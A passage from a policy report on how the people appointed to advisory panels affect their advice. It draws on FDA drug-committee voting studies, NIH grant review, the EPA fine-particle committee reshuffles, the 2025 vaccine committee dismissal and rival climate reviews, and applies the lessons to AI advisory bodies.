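|---|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 7 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Industry replaces the three strictest | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Industry replaces the three least strict | 7 | 5.9 | 2 |

Under the last rule, one lenient member is enough to set the result, regardless of whom that member replaced. On a panel that works by consensus, as the EU expert group did, who the most reluctant member is may matter more than industry's share of the seats.

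An official can also lower the median without appointing anyone from industry. Removing the members at 8, 8 and 9 and leaving their seats empty would move it from 7 to 6. A rule that excludes a category of people, as Scott Pruitt's did with EPA grant holders, could have this effect if those people tend to favor stricter rules. A researcher who counted only industry members would find no change.

### Persuasion, agendas and officials who want one answer

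None of the models above includes persuasion among panel members. In the voting example, if one member persuades both members at 7 that 5 is enough, the median drops to 6 even though the panel's membership hasn't changed.

The models also treat the question put to the panel as fixed. Suppose the official who runs the meeting allows a vote only between level 4 and no rules. All nine members of the original panel will vote for level 4, and the minutes will record a unanimous recommendation for light regulation, even though all of them wanted something stricter.

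Reputation matters when advisers expect to advise again. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a decision-maker who consults the same advocate repeatedly learns how accurate the advice is, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. Reputation discourages distortion best when the truth comes out soon. Events can disprove a forecast about next year's cyberattacks while the adviser still wants a seat, but they may not disprove a forecast about losing control of AI in the 2030s until after that. Concern for reputation can also make advice worse. Krishna and Morgan cite research by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts who speak in turn and want to look accurate may ignore their own information and repeat what others said.

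The largest omission from these models is the public, since $b$ measures only how far the adviser's preferences are from the official's. An official who wants light regulation will get the most detailed information from advisers who want it too. This gives a president a defensible reason to appoint people who agree with him, but the better information then serves his aims, which may differ from the public's.

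Every official in the models also wants to know the true risk. In practice, some officials have already decided and want a panel to endorse their decision. They learn nothing from the advice but may not mind, because it is meant for the legislators and voters who will hear that experts agreed.

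## Voting records of drug panels and grant reviewers

Models can show how a biased adviser might distort advice, but measuring the distortion requires many similar decisions, a record of each member's vote and a list of each member's ties. Panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, provide all three. Researchers have compared thousands of votes with members' declared interests. Some found that members with certain ties to drug companies vote more favorably, while others found little or no difference. Even when ties shift votes, they seldom change a panel's verdict.

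### How a drug panel works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees for drugs, medical devices, vaccines and other products. At a typical public meeting on a drug, the company that makes it (the sponsor) presents its case, FDA staff take part and members of the public may speak. The panel then discusses the evidence and often votes on whether the FDA should approve the drug.

The two FDA committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office. The FDA can add temporary members who know the subject.

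Voting members generally serve as special government employees, so conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. The FDA can waive a conflict if the interest is too small to matter or if the panel needs the member's expertise. In January 2025 one member got a waiver to discuss an injection for leg pain while owning $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The two opioid committees sent 496 invitations for their 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, and conflicts kept members away only 15 times. Because the FDA screens members before votes, the voting studies measure only the effect of the ties it allowed.

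A committee may also have one industry representative, who doesn't vote. This arrangement lets the panel hear how companies run trials or what a requirement would cost them, without giving a vote to someone exempt from the conflict rules. But the representative can still influence the voters. The FDA has described a member's contribution to the discussion as "the main impact each member provides".

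### The 2025 limit on company employees

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, restricted employees of FDA-regulated companies from serving as official members of the agency's panels. "The scientific evaluation of new products should be independent," he said in the FDA announcement. Company employees could still attend and present their views. The policy allowed exceptions for seats required by statute and for rare cases in which only a company employee has the necessary expertise.

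Industry representatives on the drug panels had no vote, so removing them would change the vote counts only if their arguments had been swaying other members. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter guessed that the FDA might remove them only from older committees, because officials have read a 1997 law as requiring an industry representative on every committee created since then.

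By December 2025 the administration had canceled "pretty much all" of the panels' meetings, according to a researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The researcher said it had also convened ad hoc panels whose members seemed to have intellectual conflicts of interest on its favorite topics. FDA officials told GAO that the agency's "expert panels" are not subject to FACA.

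In July 2026 a regular FDA advisory committee met to consider peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wants to make easier to get. The FDA had restricted several of them three years earlier over safety concerns. The Associated Press had reported in June that the panel would include people who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The panel voted 8–6, with one abstention, to let specialized pharmacies use two of the peptides (RAPS, 2026, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). FDA staff had advised against it, and Semuels (2026, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*) called the decision "highly unusual".

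One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the choice of members could easily have decided the result. The 2025 policy offered little protection against this, because it barred company employees but not independent experts who promote a treatment or experts whom officials pick for agreeing with them.

Makary has since left the FDA, and it is unclear how strictly the agency still applies the policy. In September 2026 the agency began a national search for voting experts and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). Two months later it got another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

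Makary had also promised a larger role for patients and caregivers, who can have industry ties of their own. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11%, the group's funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Many of these roles went unmentioned at the meetings. The study did not test whether the ties affected votes, but it suggests that replacing company employees with advocates can swap visible industry ties for less visible ones.

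### Do members with ties vote differently?

Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers, conducted the first large study. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006) draws on the transcripts of 221 drug-panel meetings held from 2001 through 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings. To study voting, the researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific drug. They compared the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes, which can't reveal a difference.

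Members with any declared tie were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, about 66% of those with ties would. The paper describes this as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favor the drug, but the ratio is for individual members' votes.

Members tied to a competitor of the sponsor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the sponsor's drug, even though its approval might hurt the competitor. For members tied to the sponsor itself, the ratio was 0.74, but only 11 meetings could be used and the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could be in either direction. The researchers suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a favorable attitude toward the industry in general. If so, the tie may not have caused the vote, and making a member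 sell shares the day before a meeting would do little to change it.

A larger study commissioned by the FDA in 2009 found no statistically significant link between members' ties to companies and their votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), by the Kanter cited above, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, enough to separate members tied only to the sponsor from members tied to several companies.

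| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and at least one competitor | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

Odds ratios look larger than the changes in probability behind them. According to the New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), drug panel members overall voted for the sponsor 52% of the time. The rate was 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

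Companies probably invite scientists who already think well of their drugs, which may partly explain the striking advisory-board result. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, calculated from its p-value.

Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties to several companies. Many readers took this to show that such ties cancel out, which is a stronger claim. The same rough arithmetic suggests that a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the two groups voted alike. Officials shouldn't treat a consultant with five clients as neutral on this evidence.

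Joseph Golec and James Cooper reached a different result in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019). They found a consistent but weak link between industry ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which ties a researcher counts, so any single figure for the effect of industry ties may be misleading.

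The members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports that links to advocacy groups also mattered, and that average expertise dropped sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. This suggests that the excluded members were, on average, more expert than those who remained. The panels' advice did not necessarily get worse, since a less expert panel may still reach the right answer on most drugs.

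Cancer panels show why officials hesitate to exclude people with conflicts of interest. The FDA's cancer-drug committee received 24 conflict waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, more than any of its other drug committees, probably in part because many leading cancer specialists work with companies. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review in which this committee voted on whether three immunotherapies should keep six approvals that the FDA had granted on early evidence. Members with waivers voted to keep the approvals more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for the others. Excluding the members with waivers would have changed one of the six verdicts.

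In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies of FDA panels and found mixed evidence that financial ties affect members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for public speakers, who had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony if they had financial ties. Selection probably explains much of this difference, because the FDA chooses and screens panel members, while companies can recruit supportive patients and pay for their travel. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting.

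### From one member's vote to the panel's verdict

Financial ties to drug companies can change how members vote without changing what the panel recommends. In February 2005, a 32-member panel voted on three painkillers that raised the risk of heart trouble: Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra, and Vioxx, which Merck had already withdrawn. A review of public records later found that ten of the members had done work for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug.

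The Associated Press reported the full tallies. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* gives the ten members' votes on Bextra, and California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* gives their votes on Vioxx and their total for all three drugs. Subtracting the ten members' votes from the full tallies gives these results, with votes for the drug first.

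| Drug | All 32 members | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstaining | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstaining |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Overall, 93% of the votes by members with ties favored the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by other members. The gap was much larger for Bextra and Vioxx than for Celebrex, and it changed the outcome only for those two. Two switched votes would have reversed the result on Vioxx, and three would have reversed it on Bextra. If all ten members with ties had switched sides on Celebrex, the vote would still have favored the drug 21 to 11.

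Subtracting the votes of the ten panelists with company ties doesn't prove that company money changed how they voted. The ten may have included more specialists who treated patients with severe pain, and such doctors might have favored the drugs anyway. The panel's votes also had limited effect. Less than two months later, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Merck never brought Vioxx back.

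The painkiller meeting was also unusual. When Lurie and colleagues recalculated the results of the meetings they studied without the members who had ties, no verdict changed. Removing those members made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight. But those counts are weak evidence of bias, because up to half of the votes unanimously favored the drug, and removing any member from such a vote shrinks the margin, whether or not that member has ties.

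Simple arithmetic explains why verdicts so rarely change. A typical meeting in the study had about 13 voters. Suppose three of them had ties only to the sponsor, and each was 11 percentage points more likely to support it, as in Pham-Kanter's results:

$$3 \times 0.11 \approx 0.33$$

On average, the members' ties would add a third of a vote, which matters only when the vote is very close. On a panel with ten such members, they would add about one vote, which would matter somewhat more often. An official judging whether a panel's ties are dangerous therefore needs to know both how many members have them and how evenly the other members are split.

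The FDA makes the final decision on drug approvals. Between 2010 and 2021 it followed its panels' advice on drugs in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When they disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favor approval. If a panel without industry ties had voted against more drugs, the FDA might have approved some of them anyway.

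### How members influence each other

Subtracting the votes of members with ties assumes that those members did not influence anyone else. Until 2007, members of FDA panels voted aloud, one after another. If the first five all voted for a drug, a cardiologist who leaned slightly against it might reasonably decide that they had noticed something and vote for it too. Economists call this herding. The sixth vote would then look like an independent judgment, although it mostly repeated the first five.

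The FDA switched its advisory committees to simultaneous voting in 2007, so members could no longer see others' votes before casting their own. The votes remained public (Urfalino and Costa 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*). *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord 2019) used the switch to measure herding. Experts who see the same strong evidence will often agree under either system, but members could copy earlier votes only under the old one. Comparing how closely votes matched before and after the switch therefore helps to separate copying from agreement based on the evidence.

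They estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes, because in most cases the earlier votes agreed with the member's own view or were too divided to override it. On a panel of 13, that is about one vote per meeting, more than the third of a vote that company ties added in the example above. The two effects can also combine, since colleagues without ties may have followed a respected member with a company tie if that member voted early.

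Unanimous verdicts fell from about 45% of questions to 26% after the switch to simultaneous voting. Some of that drop could reflect changes in the panels' membership, because Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in a law passed the year of the switch, and the FDA granted fewer from late 2008. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, who studied 17 years of records from more than 500 meetings, also favor simultaneous voting, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. Members can still persuade each other during the discussion under either voting method.

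All of Lurie's meetings and most of the years in Pham-Kanter's data come from the period of sequential voting. If members with ties swayed their colleagues, comparing members with and without ties at the same meeting would understate the influence of the ties. To check for this, Lurie and colleagues tested whether panels with a larger share of members with ties voted more favorably overall, and found no relationship. But with only 76 meetings, about drugs of very different quality, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

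### Grant reviewers know more and favor their own field

The drug studies can show that members with ties vote differently, but not whether they vote better or worse. A study of medical research grants comes closer to showing that. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score funding applications. The scientists who understand a proposal best often work in the same area, and may want that area to get more money.

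Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured both effects. In simplified form, suppose a reviewer gives a project the score

$$S = \alpha + \beta R + \gamma Q + \delta RQ,$$

where $Q$ is the project's true quality and $R$ is 1 if the project is in the reviewer's own area and 0 if it isn't. Favoritism shows up as a positive $\beta$: related projects get extra points whatever their quality. Better judgment shows up as a positive $\delta$: the reviewer's scores respond more strongly to quality when the reviewer knows the field.

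Suppose $Q$ is 0 for a weak project and 1 for a strong one, with $\alpha=5$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=1.5$. Reviewers then give the weak project 5 and the strong one 6 outside their own area, compared with 5.5 and 8 inside it. They inflate both scores in their own area, but they also separate good work from bad much more clearly, and a weak project from their area still scores below a strong one from elsewhere. If $\beta$ were 2, the weak project from their area would score 7, above the strong one from elsewhere.

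Li found that the NIH's reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. The benefits of their knowledge "weakly" outweighed the harm from their bias, so choosing only impartial reviewers might lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds. This finding is direct evidence for the trade-off between knowledge and bias in the formal models.

A narrow advantage in individual funding decisions may not settle the question, however. Li told the American Economic Association in an interview that a "clubby" field can discourage outsiders from entering it at all. A study of the applications that panels received leaves out any that these outsiders might have submitted.

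The bias Li measured also comes from intellectual closeness, not money. It is more like an AI safety researcher's preference for funding their own approach than a chief executive's judgment of a law that would cost the company billions. The result supports seating specialists despite their attachment to their field, but gives much weaker support for seating people with large financial stakes.

### Applying the results to AI panels

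The FDA results are hard to apply to AI advisory bodies, most obviously because members of those bodies can have much larger financial ties. In the years that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Jacob DeWitte of PCAST held Oklo shares worth more than 5,000 times that amount. Most of the FDA members with ties were academics who consulted for companies or owned some stock, and they had other careers to protect. The effect of 11 percentage points found for them might greatly underestimate the effect for a founder or chief executive. Studies of FDA votes can't measure by how much, because the FDA doesn't let people with stakes that large vote.

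A drug panel usually judges one company's product, so a competitor's consultant may have a reason to be critical. An AI panel more often considers a rule for the whole industry, which gives rivals similar interests unless the rule would hurt some of them more than others. For example, a restriction on publishing a model's weights would hurt only the developers that publish them.

The FDA's meetings on general scientific issues resemble the work of AI advisory bodies more closely than its meetings on single drugs do. Members and consultants declared ties in 34% of their appearances at the general meetings, compared with 23% at the single-drug meetings, and the transcripts lacked details for 60% of those ties, compared with 14%. Lurie and colleagues had to leave the general meetings out of their voting analysis. The FDA classified the 2005 painkiller meeting as a general one because it covered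 several companies' drugs, and the voting gap between members with and without ties was far larger there than in the studies of single drugs. But reporters picked out that meeting because of its close votes and large conflicts, so it can't show what is typical.

AI panels do not publish how each member voted, and many negotiate a joint report, so researchers cannot remove the industry members' votes to see whether the advice would have changed.

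Some of the lessons do not depend on voting. Members defer to each other, so an AI panel will learn more about what they independently think if it asks everyone for a written opinion before the discussion than if it lets its most famous member speak first. A panel that excludes everyone with industry ties may also lose expertise, as FDA panels seem to have. The loss could be greater in AI, where few people outside frontier developers have trained or tested the largest models. To find out whether the lost knowledge outweighs the reduced bias, a researcher would need a later measure of which recommendations were good, as Li had for grants.

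## Different panels asked the same scientific question

Comparing two whole panels avoids a weakness of the voting studies because each panel's advice already reflects any persuasion among its members.

### How closely a pair of panels resembles an experiment

An ideal experiment would give the same question and evidence to two panels drawn by lottery from one pool of experts. Governments don't do this. The nearest substitutes arise by accident, when an outside group takes up a question while an official committee is still working on it, or when an official replaces a committee's members and the new ones return to the same question. If the question $q$ and the evidence $e$ stay the same, a researcher can observe something close to both $A(P,q,e)$ and $A(P',q,e)$.

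Panels asked the same scientific question often differ in more than their membership. New studies appear between one panel and the next, and a new official may reword the question, shorten the deadline or invite different speakers. The panels may also share members, in which case any agreement between them partly reflects the same people holding the same views.

New members also tend to arrive with a new official who wants a different answer, so the replacements aren't random. Pairs of panels that disagree are more likely to become famous, since few reporters cover a reshuffled committee that repeats the old advice. These pairs can therefore show that membership can change advice, but not how often it does.

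### Fine particles: how the EPA changed its advisers

The best-documented pair concerns fine particles, which are specks of soot and other pollution no more than 2.5 microns across. They can enter the lungs and bloodstream. Since 2012 the EPA had limited them to an average of 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air over a year and 35 over 24 hours. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review such limits every five years with advice from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. An administrator who departs from the committee's advice must explain why.

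The committee's members used to come largely from universities and private research institutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*. The EPA also added specialist panels, because seven members can't cover all the disciplines involved. Jonathan Samet, a former chair of the committee, told Congress that the draft science assessment for particles alone ran to almost 1,900 pages.

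Scott Pruitt began changing the membership in 2017. He barred scientists who held EPA grants, removed Ron Wyzga of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, and brought in state officials, E&E News reported in *Boards add industry and state officials, drop scientists*. In May 2018 he moved up the deadline for the particle review by about two years, to the end of 2020.

His successor, Andrew Wheeler, completed the replacement of the whole committee by naming five new members on October 10, 2018, according to a CNN report carried by FOX61 (2018). Elizabeth Anne Sheppard lost her seat even though she had given up her part in a research grant to keep it. Wheeler also disbanded the specialist panel on particles, whose members learned of their dismissal by email (E&E News' *EPA scraps science panel*). He later described disbanding the panel as streamlining.

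*Meet 7 science advisers under Trump* (Chemnick, 2019) profiled the new committee. Its chair, Tony Cox, was a consultant who disputed the link between fine particles and deaths. He had worked for the American Petroleum Institute since the 1980s, and his past clients included Exxon Mobil. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had nominated him. Four members worked for air or health agencies in Texas, Georgia, Utah and Jefferson County, Alabama. Timothy Lewis had recently retired from the Army Corps of Engineers and planned to step down. Mark Frampton, a lung specialist at the University of Rochester, was the only academic.

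None of the seven members worked mainly for a company that the limits would affect, and one of them, Cox, had ties to industry through clients. Counting only industry ties misses the interests of state agencies, which have to bring their own air into compliance and so may dislike stricter limits. The Texas agency had challenged an earlier tightening of the ozone limit.

The committee's mix of disciplines had changed too. Most of the evidence on particles comes from epidemiology, which compares illness and death across populations, and the committee had no epidemiologist (Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Panel Tasked With Reviewing Soot Standard Lacks Key Expert*). The dismissed specialists, writing as Former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel (2018), warned that its seven members lacked the expertise for the job. When the committee itself asked for more help in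 April 2019, the EPA supplied 12 outside consultants, including a retired employee of the utility Southern Company, instead of bringing the specialists back.

### Two answers from the same draft

In September 2019, EPA staff released a draft assessment that favored a lower annual limit. They estimated that in 47 urban areas, air that just met the existing limits would still lead to about 16,000 to 17,000 deaths a year from one form of heart disease. Cutting the annual limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter would reduce the health risk from particles by 21% to 27%.

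The committee met in late October and voted 4–2 to keep the annual limit at 12. All its members agreed to keep the 24-hour limit at 35. Frampton dissented on the annual limit and thought the evidence supported going as low as 8 (Reilly, 2019, *EPA study rebuked in escalating clash over soot standards*).

The EPA set out both sides' reasoning in its 2020 proposal. The majority accepted that death rates are higher where the air contains more particles, but thought the studies had not ruled out other explanations. They also said that cutting particle pollution had not clearly reduced deaths, and that the staff had treated correlations as causes in their estimates. The dissenters replied that studies had repeatedly found the same link in different places, periods and populations, and that laboratory experiments showed how particles could do the damage. They found it "highly unlikely" that other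 causes could explain the entire link.

Two weeks before the committee's vote, and exactly a year after losing their positions, the dismissed specialists had met on their own and reviewed the same draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting. Its published list of the panel's members has 15 university researchers, one scientist from the Desert Research Institute, three current or former staff of state agencies or their regional association, and Wyzga, who had retired by then.

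They recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10 and a 24-hour limit between 25 and 30, according to Goldman (2019), in *The Experts Have Spoken*. They also called the arguments for keeping the existing limits "specious". Nineteen members, including Wyzga, the only one from an industry-funded institute, then backed stricter limits in *The need for a tighter particulate-matter air-quality standard* (Frey, Adams and colleagues, 2020).

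The Union of Concerned Scientists, which hosted the meeting, campaigns for stricter pollution rules, and the specialists may have wanted to contradict the administrator who had fired them. But the EPA had chosen them years before the dispute, so it is hard to argue that the Union picked them for their conclusion. Cox said that his conclusions rested "solely" on the facts and data. He had publicly expressed doubts about particles before his appointment, so he may well have believed the majority's advice.

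Wheeler's EPA kept both limits in December 2020.

### The 2022 committee

After Joe Biden took office, the EPA's new administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the committee. The agency announced on June 10, 2021 that it would reconsider the decision on particles, and named seven new committee members a week later. Regan's leaning was therefore known when he chose his advisers, as Wheeler's had been.

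Sheppard returned as chair. Judith Chow had also belonged to the dismissed panel, and Frampton and James Boylan, the official from Georgia, had served on the 2019 committee. The other three members came from Yale, Georgia State University and the University of North Texas. A larger panel of specialists again assisted the committee. Sheppard signed the committee's March 2022 letter. Testimony from the NAAQS Regulatory Review & Rulemaking Coalition (2023), an industry group, cites that letter.

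This committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, as the EPA explained in its 2024 rule. The members disagreed about how much lower to go.

| Group | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Official committee, 2019: majority | Keep 12 | Keep 35 |
| Official committee, 2019: minority | Below 12; as low as 8 for Frampton | Keep 35 |
| Dismissed specialists, 2019 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
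| Official committee, 2022: majority | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| Official committee, 2022: minority | 10–11 | Keep 35 |

On the panels' figures, membership rather than new evidence explains the whole gap between the ranges recommended in 2019 and 2022. The science assessment used in 2019 covered studies only up to about January 2018, while the 2022 committee also reviewed selected work published through 2021. The dismissed specialists allow a rough test of whether that newer work mattered. They read the same draft in the same month as the official 2019 committee, yet the two groups' annual limits were 2 to 4 micrograms apart. The 2022 majority had newer evidence than the specialists but recommended the same range.

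That calculation is too simple because the two panels shared members. The Environmental Protection Network (2022), a group of former EPA staff, praised the 2022 panel for combining "former and new panelists", and people who had already defended 8 to 10 in public were likely to defend it again. New evidence may also have helped make the panel unanimous against a limit of 12. Some members of the 2019 committee had asked for studies that did more to rule out other causes of death. The EPA then reviewed several and judged that they strengthened the case that the particles themselves caused the deaths. The skeptics' objection probably improved the review, because researchers could test it.

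The specialists seem less neutral in their reading of the evidence on the 24-hour limit. EPA staff, every member of the 2019 committee and administrators from both parties favored keeping it at 35, and only the dismissed specialists and the 2022 majority wanted 25 to 30. The specialists and the 2022 majority may have been right, but a panel made up mostly of academic health researchers could lean toward strict limits for the same sort of reason that a panel of state regulators leans toward looser ones.

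Regan set the annual limit at 9 in 2024 and left the 24-hour limit unchanged. Donald Trump's second administration dismissed the clean-air committee again in January 2025, and its EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the agency's new annual limit. The court refused in June 2026, in an opinion that the Commonwealth of Kentucky (2026) attached to its request for Supreme Court review.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

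In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee recommends who should get which vaccines, and its advice helps determine what insurers must cover. Kennedy wrote that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee.

Genevieve Kanter, whose work on drug panels appears above, and colleagues checked how common those conflicts had been. They reported in JAMA in August 2025 that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most of the conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members had reported personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees, royalties or shares. At a rate of 5%, a committee of 17 would have about one member with a conflict:

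$$17 \times 0.05 \approx 0.9$$

The study relied on members' own declarations, so it could have missed undeclared ties. Kennedy pointed to a government inspection that found something missing from 97% of the 2007 disclosure forms it examined from several advisory committees. But an incomplete form doesn't necessarily hide a payment, and the inspection was 16 years old.

His department gave another reason in the same announcement. It said that without the removals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

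Kennedy named eight new members two days later, and one withdrew before the first meeting. Some had campaigned against vaccines or criticized vaccine policy. Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff had been paid experts in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, so their financial ties were to the industry's opponents. More appointments followed in September. Medical groups have challenged the new membership in court.

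| Subject | Earlier advice | New committee's vote |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | Everyone aged six months or older (June 2024, 11–0) | Individual decision, usually with a clinician (September 2025, 12–0) |
| Flu vaccine with the preservative thimerosal | Any approved flu vaccine suited to the person's age | Only versions without thimerosal (June 2025, 5–1, one abstention) |
| Hepatitis B vaccine at birth | All healthy newborns, within 24 hours | Individual decision if the mother tests negative (December 2025, 8–3) |
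| Combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot | Allowed for a first dose, with separate shots as the default | Separate shots only, under age four (September 2025, 8–3, one abstention) |

The hepatitis B change was the sharpest, because the earlier advice had stood for years and no major safety finding had overturned it. Cody Meissner, whom Kennedy had appointed, voted against the change and said it would do harm. The committee changed the advice on the combined shot less than headlines suggested, since its predecessors had already preferred separate shots for the first dose.

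COVID-19 vaccine advice is a poor test of whether changing the members changed the advice, because the old committee's own working group had been considering whether to recommend the vaccine only for people at higher risk before the dismissals. About three-quarters of the group favored that, so the recommendation would probably have narrowed whoever sat on the committee. The new members also continued to endorse annual flu vaccination and voted 5–2 to recommend a new Merck antibody that protects babies against a common lung infection. A committee intent on opposing drug companies would presumably have rejected the antibody.

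The evidence presented to the panel changed along with its members. At the June meeting, Lyn Redwood gave the presentation on thimerosal. She is a former leader of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy once chaired. Government staff had prepared a paper that found no link between thimerosal and developmental disorders, but the health department removed it from the meeting's website. Nobody can tell how the same seven members would have voted if they had heard the staff's full case.

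In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, and after the December vote it continued to support a hepatitis B dose for every newborn. Kennedy objected that vaccine makers donate to the academy, which is true. But the academy's advice on newborns matched what the government's committee had advised for years, when hardly any committee members declared ties to those companies.

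### Five climate advisers and the National Academies

Energy Secretary Chris Wright formed the Energy Department's Climate Working Group in 2025 without dismissing anyone. He picked five researchers to review how greenhouse gases affect the United States: John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, climatologist Judith Curry, physicist Steven Koonin and economist Ross McKitrick. All five had publicly questioned mainstream views of climate change.

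The department published their report in July 2025, on the day the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but wrote that the warming appeared to be "less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

The National Academies, private bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government on science, announced their own review in August and published it in September. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it. The committee wrote that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

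The two groups worked within months of each other and had access to the same literature. The Energy Department's five-member working group wrote its draft in about two months, and the academies took about six weeks from announcement to publication. The two disagreed partly because they emphasized different evidence. The working group stressed that American records show no clear long-term increase in hurricanes, tornadoes or droughts, and that heat waves were severe in the 1930s. The academies put more weight on recent extreme heat, heavier rainfall and effects on health. A reader could accept several of the working group's statements about particular kinds of weather and still reject its conclusion about total damage.

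Their assignments also differed somewhat. Wright asked for a critical review of the conventional account, and the academies asked whether the 2009 finding still held. The academies paid for their study themselves, so no government sponsor chose that committee. But they timed it to influence the EPA's decision, and James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called it partisan.

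More than 85 climate researchers separately published a critique of the working group's report. This shows that the five were far from typical of their field, which Wright presumably knew when he chose them. He wrote that he "exerted no control over their conclusions", but he probably didn't need to, since Koonin, for one, had already published a skeptical book on the subject. The EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026, mostly on legal grounds, so the report may have affected the result less than the fight over it suggested.

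### Industry's share hardly changed

Industry's share of seats did not change much, which suggests that it did not drive these changes in advice. The dismissed particle panel had one retired scientist from a utility-funded institute among 20 members, and the 2019 committee had one consultant with oil-industry clients among seven. The outgoing vaccine committee probably had about one member with a declared conflict. None of the five climate advisers worked for a fossil fuel company, although Koonin had been BP's chief scientist until 2009.

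The appointers' aims had changed much more. Pruitt and Wheeler belonged to an administration committed to loosening environmental rules. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years. Wright, who chose the climate panel, had run a fracking company. His was the strongest industry tie in the climate case, but a count of members' ties would not have included it.

Industry gained from some of these choices. Oil companies and utilities had reasons to welcome the particle and climate advice. Cox held only one seat, but his clients might matter more because he led the committee. Vaccine makers, however, stood to lose sales from most of the new committee's votes. Appointers who wanted to help an industry and an appointer hostile to one used much the same method of choosing people whose opinions were already public.

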